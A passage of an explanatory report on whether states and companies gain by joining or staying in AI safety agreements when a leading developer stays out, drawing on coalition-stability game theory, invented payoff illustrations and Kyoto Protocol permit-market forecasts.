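# Incentives to join or remain in AI safety agreements when a leading developer stays out

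## What does it mean for a leading AI developer to stay out of an agreement?

An AI safety agreement is an arrangement in which states or companies limit how they build or release advanced AI, or let outsiders check their work, on the understanding that others do the same. The members hope to reduce risks that fall on everyone, regardless of who built the system: cyberattacks, help with biological and other weapons, and AI that its operators can no longer control. How much they can reduce these risks depends on who joins. A leading developer is a state or company at or near the front of AI capability, whose conduct changes the risk everyone faces. Little changes if a country with no large data centres stays out, but if the United States, China, or a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic does, the members restrain themselves while much of the danger continues outside the agreement.

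A signatory is a party that has joined an agreement and is bound by its terms, legally or politically. An abstainer is a party that could join but never does, or that joins and later withdraws. Diplomats also use "signatory" for a state that signs a treaty but never ratifies it. Here, such a state counts as an abstainer because it has not accepted the treaty's limits.

### What an agreement can require

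*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the proposals published since 2023. Most base their rules on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute tends to bring more capability, and chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, so inspectors can find and count them. A developer that trains a model with more compute than a set threshold takes on duties. The proposed thresholds run from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only a joint international laboratory may train models, and a few add a third above which nobody may train them.

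An agreement's training-compute threshold largely determines which developers it restricts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 was trained with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 with 5 × 10^26, though it marks both figures as speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is 4.2 × 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered the two American models but not the Chinese one, and a threshold of 10^24 would have covered all three, which date from 2025. The threshold would also have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

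An agreement can instead limit capability directly, by making further training or release depend on how a model performs in tests for dangerous skills. These limits are closer to the danger itself but harder to verify. Scholefield and colleagues note that testers cannot yet build evaluations that are both reliable and comprehensive, and the UK's AI Security Institute says its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. Members may also have to report large training runs and open their security practices to auditors. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would let an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, pause development when they judge the risk unacceptable.

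Companies cannot join a treaty. A treaty binds states in international law, and each state must then bind its own companies through domestic law. Companies instead make commitments to one another, to governments or to the public. Breaking these commitments usually carries no legal penalty, though a legislature can later make them legal duties. States make voluntary commitments too. According to Scholefield and colleagues, many existing international initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. The same is true of most AI summit agreements and company codes.

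A "binding" agreement can be harder to enforce than the word suggests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty among the NATO states and China, and assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres. A great power would then comply mainly to protect its reputation, which is also what a voluntary code relies on. Compared with a voluntary code, a treaty makes the consequences of breaking a promise more serious and sets out how a party may lawfully leave.

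### Joining, complying and remaining

A developer decides separately whether to join an agreement, whether to comply with it in each training run, and, if the agreement allows withdrawal, whether to remain. A state can join and never comply, or comply for years and then lawfully give notice of withdrawal. Stricter inspection makes compliance more certain but joining more burdensome, so it may keep out the developers whose membership matters most.

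The decisions also affect one another. Finke argues that a signatory with too little freedom to leave becomes more likely to violate the terms. Parties can also dispute whether a state has left an agreement or violated it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even when a treaty has an exit clause, others may reject the way a state uses it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise that withdrawal as legitimate.

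A leading developer can stay out of an agreement by never joining or by withdrawing, and the two differ in timing for the other members. If the leader never joins, the others know its position before they have given anything up, so they can write looser terms or agree that their own duties begin only once it joins. If the leader withdraws, the others have already slowed work at their laboratories and opened them to inspectors, some of whom the leader may have sent.

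When one party stays out, that can also give another a reason to withdraw. Finke's representative example of when a signatory would invoke an exit clause is an outsider, previously far behind, acquiring enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit.

### A public good with a rivalry attached

Economists call something a public good when one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. Standard examples are a stable climate and the eradication of a disease. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask how well AI safety fits this definition, and it fits only partly. Suppose a developer spends a year making sure that its model will not help anyone build a pathogen. People in every country become safer, including its competitors' customers. The developer pays the whole cost but gets only a small share of the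 benefit, so markets supply too little of this work. States have the same incentive to free ride, which means benefiting from risk reduction that others pay for without contributing to it.

Some of the benefit of safety is private, since a reliable model sells better than an erratic one. A very large actor may have enough at stake to supply the public part even if others contribute nothing. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term for such actors, a "privileged group", and suggest that great powers might behave this way over AI, setting safety standards mainly to suit themselves. They add that such uncoordinated moves could still contribute to a race.

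Slowing AI development differs from providing a pure public good because developers are in a race. A country that declines to help eradicate a disease saves its contribution and still enjoys the result, but it does not get ahead of the countries that contributed. An AI developer that declines to slow down may gain customers, skilled staff or military power at the expense of those that do. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead authoritarian states, because otherwise projects that do not slow would pull ahead.

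Climate policy involves some rivalry too. A steel plant that pays for its carbon emissions competes with plants that don't, and production may move to those plants. Economists call this leakage, which means that restraint inside an agreement increases the restricted activity outside it. AI differs in degree, because the capability that members restrain is also the main thing they compete on.

### The signatory's account

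Signatory welfare is the sum of what a signatory gains and loses from an agreement. It has four parts. Risk reduction is the value the signatory places on a safer world. Compliance cost is what it spends or forgoes to keep the terms, such as testers' fees, inspections or a six-month delay in releasing a product. Competitive loss is what it loses because parties outside the agreement move ahead. Transfers are money, technology, computing capacity or other benefits that some parties give others to make joining worthwhile.

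Compliance cost alone is a poor guide to a country's incentive to join or remain in an agreement, as an invented case shows. A middle-sized country signs an agreement that requires independent specialists to test every large model. If the leading developer also signs, its laboratories need the same scarce specialists, which raises the specialists' fees, but the leader gives the country some access to its computing capacity. If the leader stays out, the country pays less for testing but doesn't get that access. The figures are in arbitrary units and compare each case with having no agreement.

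| | Leader joins | Leader stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction | +100 | +45 |
| Compliance cost | −40 | −30 |
| Competitive loss | −5 | −20 |
| Transfers received | +5 | 0 |
| Signatory welfare | +60 | −5 |

The country's compliance costs fall by a quarter (second row), but it is 65 units worse off overall. It saves 10 on testing but loses 55 in safety, 15 to a competitor that no longer waits, and the 5 it used to receive.

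To decide whether to leave, the country would have to compare staying in with being outside while the others stay in, which the bottom row does not show. Game theorists use this comparison to judge whether an agreement is stable. With other numbers, the country could still be well ahead despite the leader's absence. The size of the competitive loss depends heavily on how close the developers are to one another.

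### How far ahead the leaders are

Since 2023, every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. It says the gap could grow to nine months as Washington tightens the rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American laboratories guard against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Public release dates may also understate the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens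 to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to it, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for some time before release.

Other reports describe a gap that has nearly closed. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index called it "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* gives a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence for the autumn, when DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4.

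These percentages compare scores, and a small gap in score can correspond to a long lag in time. In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, both released in December 2025, scored 144.6 and 152.0, about 5% apart. But OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April 2025, more than seven months before DeepSeek's model came out. The lag matters more for an agreement because it indicates how long a leading member could hold back before an outsider caught up.

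The gap also differs by field. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of cyberattack skill, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A general index could therefore understate the lead in the abilities that a safety agreement would target.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, follow the frontier more closely. Epoch AI estimates that they have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026; its earlier estimate was three months. The four-month figure and the seven-month Chinese average cover different periods, so one cannot simply subtract them. No later agreement can recall a model that people have already downloaded, so a developer that stays out and releases a model openly can give its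 capabilities to people whom no government has agreed to restrain.

All these figures describe a world in which both sides are racing. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that matters is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. Part of China's capability is homegrown, and part derives from American chips, models and data. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that American laboratories' sixteenfold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese laboratories recover roughly half of it through distillation, according to ChinaTalk. If that is right, a slowdown by the leader would also slow its followers, and an outsider would gain less than the raw gap suggests. Evidence about distillation is scarce, so the figure of one half is very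 uncertain.

An American lead of six to nine months helps the members of an agreement only if the United States is one of them. If the United States joins and China stays out, the members can give up some of that lead to proceed more cautiously. They may not agree on how much to give up. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and got no clear answer. If the United States stays out, the members start behind and fall further behind with every month of restraint.

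### Why the evidence comes from climate treaties

No strict AI treaty has yet run for a decade without its most important party, but climate agreements have twice had to continue without the United States. The United States, then the largest emitter of greenhouse gases, signed the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 but never became a party, because it did not ratify the treaty and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, withdrew in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026. Economists have also modeled the world economy with and without American participation to calculate how its absence affected the costs and welfare of the countries that stayed.

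Climate agreements partly resemble AI agreements. Finke describes the AI problem as a mixture, with a chance of human extinction like that from nuclear or biological weapons and a sacrifice of short-term economic gains like that in environmental regulation. Arms control would match the rivalry better, but it offers far fewer monetary estimates because warheads, unlike carbon permits, aren't traded on a market. The climate models treat compliance cost in detail, but they cover competitive loss mainly through trade. They leave out the possibility that a party gains a military lead by staying out, since this wasn't relevant to climate agreements.

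## When is it worth signing if the leader will not?

An agreement without the leader, like any other, has to be profitable, meaning that its members gain relative to no agreement, and stable, meaning that none of them would do better by free riding. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993) set out these two conditions in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* and show that agreements meeting them exist, but that usually only a fraction of the negotiating countries sign them.

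Stability is harder to achieve than profitability, and it depends on what the other members would do if one of them left.

### Internal and external stability

The standard conditions for when signing is worthwhile come from the study of cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) models an industry of identical firms. Some form a cartel and cut output, which raises the price, and the rest sell as much as they like at that price. Every firm gains from the cartel, but the outsiders gain most. The economist George Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, whose promoters could expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

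Stigler inferred that members would keep defecting. d'Aspremont and colleagues reply that this ignores what a departure does to the price. A firm that leaves does not get what outsiders earn today. It gets what outsiders earn once the cartel has lost a member and the price has fallen. Let M(k) be the payoff to each member when k parties belong, and O(k) the payoff to each outsider. For an AI agreement, M(k) is signatory welfare. A coalition of k members is stable if it meets two conditions:

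Internal stability: M(k) ≥ O(k − 1)

External stability: O(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

A coalition of k members is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving and shrinking it to k − 1, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining and enlarging it to k + 1.

At least one stable cartel always exists when the number of firms is finite. The proof starts with a cartel of one firm and adds an outsider whenever one would gain by joining. Each enlarged cartel is internally stable, because the firms are identical and the newest member prefers being inside. The process ends when no outsider wants to join or none is left.

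A stable cartel may be small. In d'Aspremont and colleagues' numerical example, it has three members in any industry of four or more firms, so its share of the industry shrinks towards zero as the industry grows. If the firms are so small that no single departure moves the price, no cartel is stable, because a member's only reason to stay is that leaving would change what the others do.

### How many identical parties will sign

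Treaties fit this analysis because no court can force a state to join one or to stay. Barrett (1994) applied it to environmental treaties, and his *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) simplified it so that it needs only a little algebra.

Suppose there are N identical parties, and each runs one unit of a risky activity. A party that stops its unit loses c, and every party, including that one, gains b. Assume c is larger than b, so that nobody stops alone, and smaller than Nb, so that everyone would be better off if all stopped. Each party first decides whether to join the agreement. The members then jointly decide whether to stop, based on what is best for them as a group. Outsiders decide individually, and they carry on because c exceeds b.

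When a member stops a unit, a coalition of k members gains kb and loses c. The members therefore stop their units if kb is at least c. Each member then gets kb − c, and each outsider gets kb. The stable coalition size is k*, the smallest whole number at or above c/b.

- If a member leaves a coalition of k*, the remaining k* − 1 members no longer cover their costs, so they resume the activity. The leaver gets 0. By staying it would have had k*b − c, which is zero or more.
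- If an outsider joins a coalition of k*, its payoff changes from k*b to (k* + 1)b − c. That is a loss of c − b.
- If a member leaves a coalition larger than k*, the others still find it worthwhile to continue. The leaver gets (k − 1)b instead of kb − c, a gain of c − b. Members therefore drop out until only k* remain.

Coalitions smaller than k* may also exist on paper, but their members restrain nothing. In one of Barrett's examples a unit costs 4 to stop and is worth 3 to each of five countries. The ratio is 1.33, so two countries sign and three ride free. (If c/b is itself a whole number, a coalition of that size only breaks even. Barrett requires a strict gain, which makes the stable coalition one larger in that case.)

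Every member of the stable coalition is pivotal, meaning that all the others would stop exercising restraint if it left. A party the coalition doesn't need has no reason to join, however much it values the result.

The algebra determines how many parties sign but not which ones. Each party would rather stay out, but would join if the coalition would otherwise fall short. Barrett notes that if the parties choose one after another, the first N − k* stay out and the last k* sign. An early and believable refusal therefore benefits the refuser, because the remaining parties must then choose between restraint without the refuser and no restraint at all. A leader is well placed to make such a refusal if the others can still reach k* without it.

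### Why large agreements achieve little

Because k* is less than c/b + 1, each member of a stable coalition has a net gain, k*b − c, of less than b, the value to one party of a single stopped unit. An agreement that everyone signs can be stable only if c is nearly as large as Nb, and in that case there is little to gain by cooperating.

The table works this out for ten identical parties, with b set at 1. The figures are an illustration.

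| Cost of stopping a unit | Stable number of signatories | Total gain with that agreement | Total gain if all ten stopped | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 22.5 | 75 | 30% |
| 5.5 | 6 | 27 | 45 | 60% |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 100% |

When restraint requires little sacrifice relative to its value, two of ten parties can gain by restraining themselves, so the other eight can safely stay out. When it requires a large sacrifice, the parties gain only if everyone takes part, and even then they gain little. Barrett concludes that the international system sustains the least cooperation where cooperation would bring the most benefit. In his example, a country that acts gives up 149 (c) and provides a benefit of 1 (b) to every country, including itself. All 150 countries could solve the problem together, but each would gain little.

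In Barrett's account, cooperation under the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, added little to what industrial countries would have done anyway. The benefits of a ban were so large relative to its cost that each of these countries would have wanted one even if no other country acted. The treaty may therefore be a weaker counterexample than its nearly universal membership suggests. Negotiators still had to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty, which they did with payments and trade penalties.

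So far each party has either stopped its unit or not. In a chapter published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten identical countries instead choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. With no agreement, each country cuts 40 units and has a net benefit of 3,800. If two sign, they each cut 80 units and earn 4,000, while outsiders earn 4,600. A third country earns 4,600 whether it joins or not, so it loses nothing by joining. A fourth would earn 5,600 inside and 6,200 outside, so it stays out. The three-country agreement raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the stable agreement achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

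When a member leaves in this model, the others cut somewhat less, whereas in the simpler model they stop cutting altogether. This punishment is credible because cutting less is then in their own interest, but it is mild. The result of three signatories depends on the assumed shape of the costs and benefits. With other shapes, the number of signatories in the FAO chapter ranges from none to all. The finding that still holds is that an agreement among many countries improves little on having none, which Barrett (1994) found with two different models.

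Some models of environmental agreements predict few members and little success, partly because they assume that members maximise their joint welfare. This implies ambitious targets, which give members a strong incentive to leave. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, drops that assumption and notes that some real agreements have more members and more success than these models predict. For an AI agreement, this would suggest that a short testing requirement may keep more parties than a long pause, though each of them would do less.

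Stricter enforcement would not change the numbers, because Barrett's derivation already assumes that every signatory complies. The worst a cheating member can do to the others is act as if it had left. A threat strong enough to stop it from leaving would therefore also stop it from cheating, and the hard part is finding such a threat.

### Unequal parties and payments between them

A leading AI developer does much more of the risky activity than the others, and countries may disagree about how much a lower risk is worth. Because of these differences, the stability conditions apply to each party separately. Every member must do at least as well inside the coalition as it would by leaving, and every outsider must do at least as well outside as it would by joining.

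Transfers between members make the condition for staying easier to meet. *International environmental agreements among asymmetric nations* (McGinty, 2007) counts a coalition as stable if its members' total payoff exceeds the sum of what each would get by being the only one to leave. The members can then divide the total so that each does better by staying. No division can keep them all in if the total is less than that sum.

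Inequality between countries can help hold an agreement together, because it gives them something to trade. Countries that can cut pollution cheaply do more of the cutting, and countries that value the result highly pay them for it. They lose that trade if the agreement breaks up, so leaving becomes less attractive. In McGinty's simulation of 20 unequal nations, with a benefit-cost ratio of one, stable coalitions closed 47% of the gap between no cooperation and full cooperation, compared with 5% for identical nations. They also secured 72% of the possible gain in payoffs, compared with 9%.

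Singer and Musacchio (2010), in *Model of an International Environmental Agreement Among Asymmetric Nations*, applied the same model to dead satellites left in orbit, which can collide and scatter debris. They ranked 12 spacefaring nations or groups of nations by how often they launch, and tested all 4,096 possible coalitions, of which 1,280 were stable. The best stable coalition combined the three smallest launchers with the three largest and achieved 46% of the removals that full cooperation would bring. The largest had eight members but achieved only 30%, so the number of signatories was a poor guide to how much the agreement accomplished.

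In that best coalition, the biggest launcher pays all the other members to remove more satellites, because it has the most spacecraft at risk and so gains most from a cleaner orbit. A leading AI developer may be in a different position. If it runs most of the risky activity but suffers no more than anyone else when things go wrong, the others have to pay it instead.

Other studies find that inequality has much less effect. In a review of this literature, Sartzetakis (2018) reports that an earlier study by Barrett found stable coalitions of about the same size among unequal countries as among identical ones. Fuentes Albero and Rubio Jorge, in *Can International Environmental Cooperation Be Bought?*, let countries differ either in the cost of cutting pollution or in the damage they suffer. According to Sartzetakis, they find that such differences do not improve cooperation by themselves, but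 that if countries differ in damage and can pay one another, cooperation increases with the size of the difference.

In *Asymmetries in international environmental agreements*, Pavlova and de Zeeuw let countries differ both in how much they gain from polluting and in how much damage they suffer from it. They find that large coalitions can be stable even without payments between members. But these coalitions depend on members that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little damage from it. Such members hardly cut their pollution, so their signatures add little to what the agreement achieves.

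How the money is divided also matters. *Asymmetry, optimal transfers and international environmental agreements*, a working paper, tests several conventional rules numerically and reports that they fail to meet the conditions for a stable and effective agreement, while a well-designed scheme improves participation. Even then, members must keep paying. Carraro and Siniscalco find that members can enlarge a coalition with transfers they finance themselves, possibly to include every country, but only if the countries make some form of commitment.

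### An illustration with one leader and four smaller parties

In this invented example, a leader controls 60 units of risky activity, and four smaller parties control 10 each. Each unit stopped is worth 1 to each of the five parties and costs whoever stops it 3.5, so no party would stop a unit alone. A coalition stops all its members' units if it has at least four members, because four members together gain 4 from each unit stopped, while three gain only 3. The table shows the payoffs before any transfers.

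| Who signs | Units stopped | Leader's payoff | Each small signatory | Small party outside | Signatories' joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small parties | 40 | 40 | 5 | none outside | 20 |
| Leader and three small parties | 90 | −120 | 55 | 90 | 45 |
| All five | 100 | −110 | 65 | none outside | 150 |

The four small parties can form a stable agreement without the leader. Each gains 40 from all the units stopped and loses 35 by stopping its own, for a net gain of 5. If one left, the other three would resume their activity and the one that left would get nothing. The leader gains 40 without stopping anything. If it joined and stopped its 60 units, it would end up with −110.

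An agreement between the leader and three small parties would stop more than twice as many units, and its members would gain a combined 45. But the leader would lose 210 by stopping its own units and gain only 90 in return, leaving it 120 worse off unless the others compensate it. They could do so, because together they would gain 165.

An agreement among all five parties would produce the largest joint gain, 150. Without transfers it fails, because both the leader and the small parties have a reason to leave. A small party that leaves gets 90 instead of 65, since the remaining four still find it worthwhile to continue. Transfers don't solve the problem. By McGinty's test, the members would need a joint gain of 400 to keep everyone in, which is 90 for each of the four small parties and 40 for the leader, but they have only 150.

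An agreement that can survive without the leader can also weaken the leader's reason to join. If nothing happens without the leader, it will join the three small parties for any payment above 120. If it expects the four small parties to go ahead anyway, it already gets 40 without joining, so the payment must exceed 160. The three small parties could pay that out of their 165, but they would keep at most 5 between them, compared with 15 in their own agreement, so they do better to leave the leader out.

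The order of moves matters here too. If one small party refuses first and the others believe it, the remaining three can do nothing without the leader, so the leader can no longer count on getting 40 for free. A deal at a price between 120 and 165 then becomes possible, which stops 90 units instead of 40. The small party that refused gets 90 without paying anything.

Whether the small parties need the leader depends on the cost of stopping a unit. If it were 4.5, a coalition would need all five parties, and the four small ones would do nothing by themselves, so the leader's refusal would end the agreement. But the leader's membership would also be easier to secure, because any departure would leave everybody with zero and payments could keep all five in. Their joint gain would be only 50, down from 150. Barrett found the same pattern of easier cooperation with less to gain among identical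 parties. If the cost were 2.5, three small parties would be enough, and both the leader and the fourth small party would free-ride.

In this model, signing without the leader is worthwhile for a party if the agreement would collapse without that party and the members' combined benefit from each unit they stop still covers the cost of stopping it. The leader's size does not affect this. Its 60 units determine how much risk remains, but the small parties' 5 each would be the same if the leader had 600. The result holds only because each stopped unit has a fixed value, however much danger is left.

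### What the others do after a departure

In all these calculations, the members who remain after a departure reconsider and do whatever is best for them as a group. In the illustration, four members carry on if a fifth leaves. Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens, in *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1994), assume instead that the agreement dissolves when a group leaves, and each of the remaining parties then acts alone. They note that what a breakaway group would earn depends on what everyone else would do, which had long been an unsolved problem. They use the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. A division of the gains is in the core if no group of parties could do better by breaking away together. Chander and Tulkens prove that under their assumption, which defines a version called the gamma-core, at least one division of the full gains is always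 in the core.

In the five-party illustration, the change of assumption reverses the result. If each small party pays the leader 35, the agreement includes the leader and nobody gains by leaving. The leader then has −110 + 140 = 30, and each small party has 65 − 35 = 30. A small party that leaves now gets nothing instead of 90, because the other four stop restraining themselves. If the four small parties broke away together, they would earn 20 between them instead of 120.

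*Co-operation vs. free riding in international environmental affairs* labels the two positions the "small stable coalitions" thesis, which it attributes to Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco, and the "grand stable coalition" thesis of Chander and Tulkens. Both sides use game theory, but they disagree about whether the remaining members would give up an agreement that still benefits them. If a small party leaves the group of five, the other four can keep a joint gain of 45 by continuing. Dissolving the agreement would punish the party that left, but the four would lose that gain.

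*The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) defends the assumption by supposing that parties look ahead to the final outcome and that coalitions can freely break apart and merge again. In the illustration, the remaining four might temporarily give up their 45 if they expected this to bring the leaver back, since they would then share 120.

Barrett's analysis of repeated play suggests that parties cannot hold a large agreement together if they are free to forgive defectors, even if they meet repeatedly and care a great deal about the future. Identical parties could agree to stop cooperating forever if anyone defects, but the threat would not be believed, because after a defection they would all prefer to renegotiate and start again. Barrett therefore considers a milder rule, under which a defector must restrain for one period while the others do not. During that period, each of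 the others gets b from the defector's restraint. If they forgave the defector and everyone resumed cooperating, each would get Nb − c, where N is the number of parties and c is what each gives up by restraining. They will carry out the punishment only if b is at least as large as Nb − c, so N can be at most 1 + c/b, the same limit as in the one-off game.

The climate agreements continued after the United States left, which counts against the assumption that an agreement dissolves automatically when a member leaves. States can write dissolution into a treaty by making their duties depend on a minimum number of parties, though they may be tempted to waive the rule if membership falls below that number.

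### What the model leaves out

The model's most important omission for AI is rivalry. In the model, an abstainer harms the signatories only by failing to reduce the shared risk, not by pulling ahead of them. Barrett limits his theory to public goods and says it does not suit problems such as trade agreements.

Even mild rivalry could overturn the results, because members of stable coalitions gain so little. In the illustration, each small party gains 5 from an agreement without the leader. If each lost 6 in business or security because the leader kept progressing, they would be better off with no agreement. The leader would also want more in return for joining, since it would lose its lead in addition to the loss from stopping its units.

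The model also assumes that each stopped unit reduces risk by the same amount. That may be reasonable for accidents and misuse that occur in proportion to the number of systems in use, but it is much less reasonable for a catastrophe that a single frontier developer could cause. If most of the danger comes from the most capable system, stopping 40 units out of 100 removes far less than 40% of the danger when the leader keeps the other 60. In that case, b would be small without the leader and larger with it, and an agreement among the small parties might not be worth signing.

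Outsiders in the simple model don't react to members' actions. Singer and Musacchio found the same in their simulation, where non-members removed as many satellites as before. However, they attribute this to nearly linear benefits. If each further reduction in risk is worth less than the last, outsiders may respond to members' restraint by being less careful.

Barrett also assumes that all parties can see what the others do. A state can hide a training run more easily than its total carbon emissions, and members cannot respond to a defection they have not detected.

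The theory also does not carry over directly to companies. Barrett applies it only to states, because firms that may lawfully cooperate can sign a contract and have a court enforce it. Where competition law forbids such cooperation, firms may be unable to negotiate openly, and the assumption that members choose what is best for the group is less plausible.

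## Did the absence of the United States make the Kyoto Protocol cheaper for the rest?

Economists who modelled the treaty in 2001 and 2002 mostly expected the absence of the United States to lower costs for the remaining countries. The United States was expected to be the largest buyer of emission permits, so without it the other buyers could hope to pay less. How much less depended on the countries selling the permits, and some forecasts showed costs rising. In the forecast with the lowest cost, the treaty also cut no emissions.

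### Permits and hot air

The Kyoto Protocol limited each industrial country's greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012 to a percentage of its 1990 emissions. Together the limits were 5.2% below the 1990 level. A country could meet its limit by cutting emissions at home, or exceed it and buy permits from a country that had some to spare. Trading lowers the total cost because the cuts happen where they are cheapest. If the next tonne costs $150 to cut in one country and $40 in another, the first can pay the second to cut it, and both gain at any price in between.

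Some countries had spare permits without making any effort to cut emissions. The economies of the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe shrank after 1990, and by 1996 their emissions were 20% to 46% below the base year, but their Kyoto limits stayed close to the base-year level. Negotiators called the surplus "hot air". If Russia sells a hot-air permit to Japan, Japan emits an extra tonne and Russia emits no less than it otherwise would. The treaty's overall limit still holds, but emissions are higher than if Russia had left the permit unused.

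Löschel and Zhang (2002), in *The Economic and Environmental Implications of the US Repudiation of the Kyoto Protocol*, estimated that 352 million tonnes of carbon (MtC) of hot air would be available in 2010, 296 from the former Soviet Union and 56 from Eastern Europe. They expected the United States to exceed its limit by 514 MtC, and the four other regions that needed permits (OECD Europe, Japan, Canada, and Australia with New Zealand) to exceed theirs by a combined 298 MtC.

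With the United States in the treaty, the buyers were short by 812 MtC. Hot air covered less than half of that, so some countries had to make real cuts, and permits had a price. Without the United States, the shortage was 298 MtC, and the hot air covered all of it with 54 MtC left over. If the sellers compete, a surplus drives the permit price to zero.

### Five forecasts for 2010

To turn these quantities into costs, Löschel and Zhang needed to know how expensive it is to cut emissions in each region. They ran POLES, a model of the world energy system, under tighter and tighter carbon limits and recorded what the last tonne cost each time. They then fitted a curve to the results for each region:

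Cost of the last tonne = α × (amount cut)^β

For OECD Europe, α is 0.114 and β is 1.369, with the amount in MtC and the cost in dollars. If Europe had to meet its target alone, it would cut 168 MtC. The last tonne would cost $127, and the total cost, the area under the curve, would be $9.0 billion. If Europe can buy permits at $40.7, it cuts 73 MtC at home, the point at which the next tonne would cost as much as a permit. Those cuts cost $1.26 billion. Permits for the other 95 MtC cost $3.85 billion, for a total of $5.1 billion.

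Löschel and Zhang calculated the market price for one case with the United States and four without it, which differ in how the sellers behave. In one, the sellers compete. In another, they form a cartel and sell only the quantity that brings in the most money. In a third, the former Soviet Union and Eastern Europe act as rivals, each choosing how much to sell based on what the other sells. In the last, only the former Soviet Union limits its sales, and Eastern Europe sells as much as it profitably can at the resulting price.

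| | Price per tonne of carbon | Cost to OECD Europe | Cost to all four buying regions | Sellers' net gain | Real cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US in, sellers compete | $40.7 | $5.1bn | $9.3bn | $17.5bn | 460 MtC |
| US out, sellers compete | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US out, sellers form a cartel | $65.9 | $7.1bn | $13.1bn | $8.3bn | 172 MtC |
| US out, two rival sellers | $45.6 | $5.6bn | $10.1bn | $7.5bn | 146 MtC |
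| US out, only the former Soviet Union holds back | $35.6 | $4.6bn | $8.4bn | $6.2bn | 140 MtC |

The buying regions' costs leave out the United States, but the emission cuts in the first row include its share. Each cut is relative to what emissions would have been in 2010 without the treaty.

Europe's compliance cost without the United States could therefore fall to zero or rise by about 40%, depending on what the sellers do. A cartel would sell only 126 MtC, about a third of the hot air, because selling less would bring in more revenue, all of it profit since hot air costs nothing to produce. Even so, the four buying regions would pay less than the $18.2 billion cost of meeting their targets without trading.

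When the price is zero, no region makes any cuts. The four buying regions emit what they would have with no treaty and cover the excess with hot air. In the other three cases without the United States, the buyers cut emissions at home only because the sellers keep some of the hot air off the market.

A signatory that cares about the climate would compare its own costs with the carbon the whole agreement removes. With the United States in, Europe pays about $11 for each tonne removed. With the United States out, it pays about $41 a tonne if the permit sellers form a cartel, and $33 if only the former Soviet Union holds back permits. In the second case, Europe's total bill is 10% lower than with the United States in, but the agreement removes 70% less carbon.

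### What the sellers lose

Most of the buyers' savings are income that the sellers lose. If the United States leaves and the sellers compete, the four buying regions save $9.3 billion. They would have spent about $7.2 billion of that on permits and the rest on emissions cuts at home. The sellers also lose about $12.4 billion in sales to the United States. The former Soviet Union's net gain from trading falls from $14.4 billion, or 1.66% of its GDP, to zero.

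Even by forming a cartel, the sellers earn only $8.3 billion, less than half of what they would have gained by competing with one another if the United States had stayed in the market. The US withdrawal could therefore make membership cheaper for Europe and Japan but much less attractive for Russia and Ukraine.

These sums were small for the buyers, with Europe's compliance cost only 0.06% of its GDP even in the cartel case. Bodansky (2002), a law professor who had coordinated climate policy at the US State Department, concluded that if countries made full use of trading, the remaining members would meet their targets at minimal cost and their firms would suffer little from competing with American ones. He added that it was unclear whether Russia would sell at the market price, form a cartel or keep its permits for later.

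### Separating the departure from the cartel

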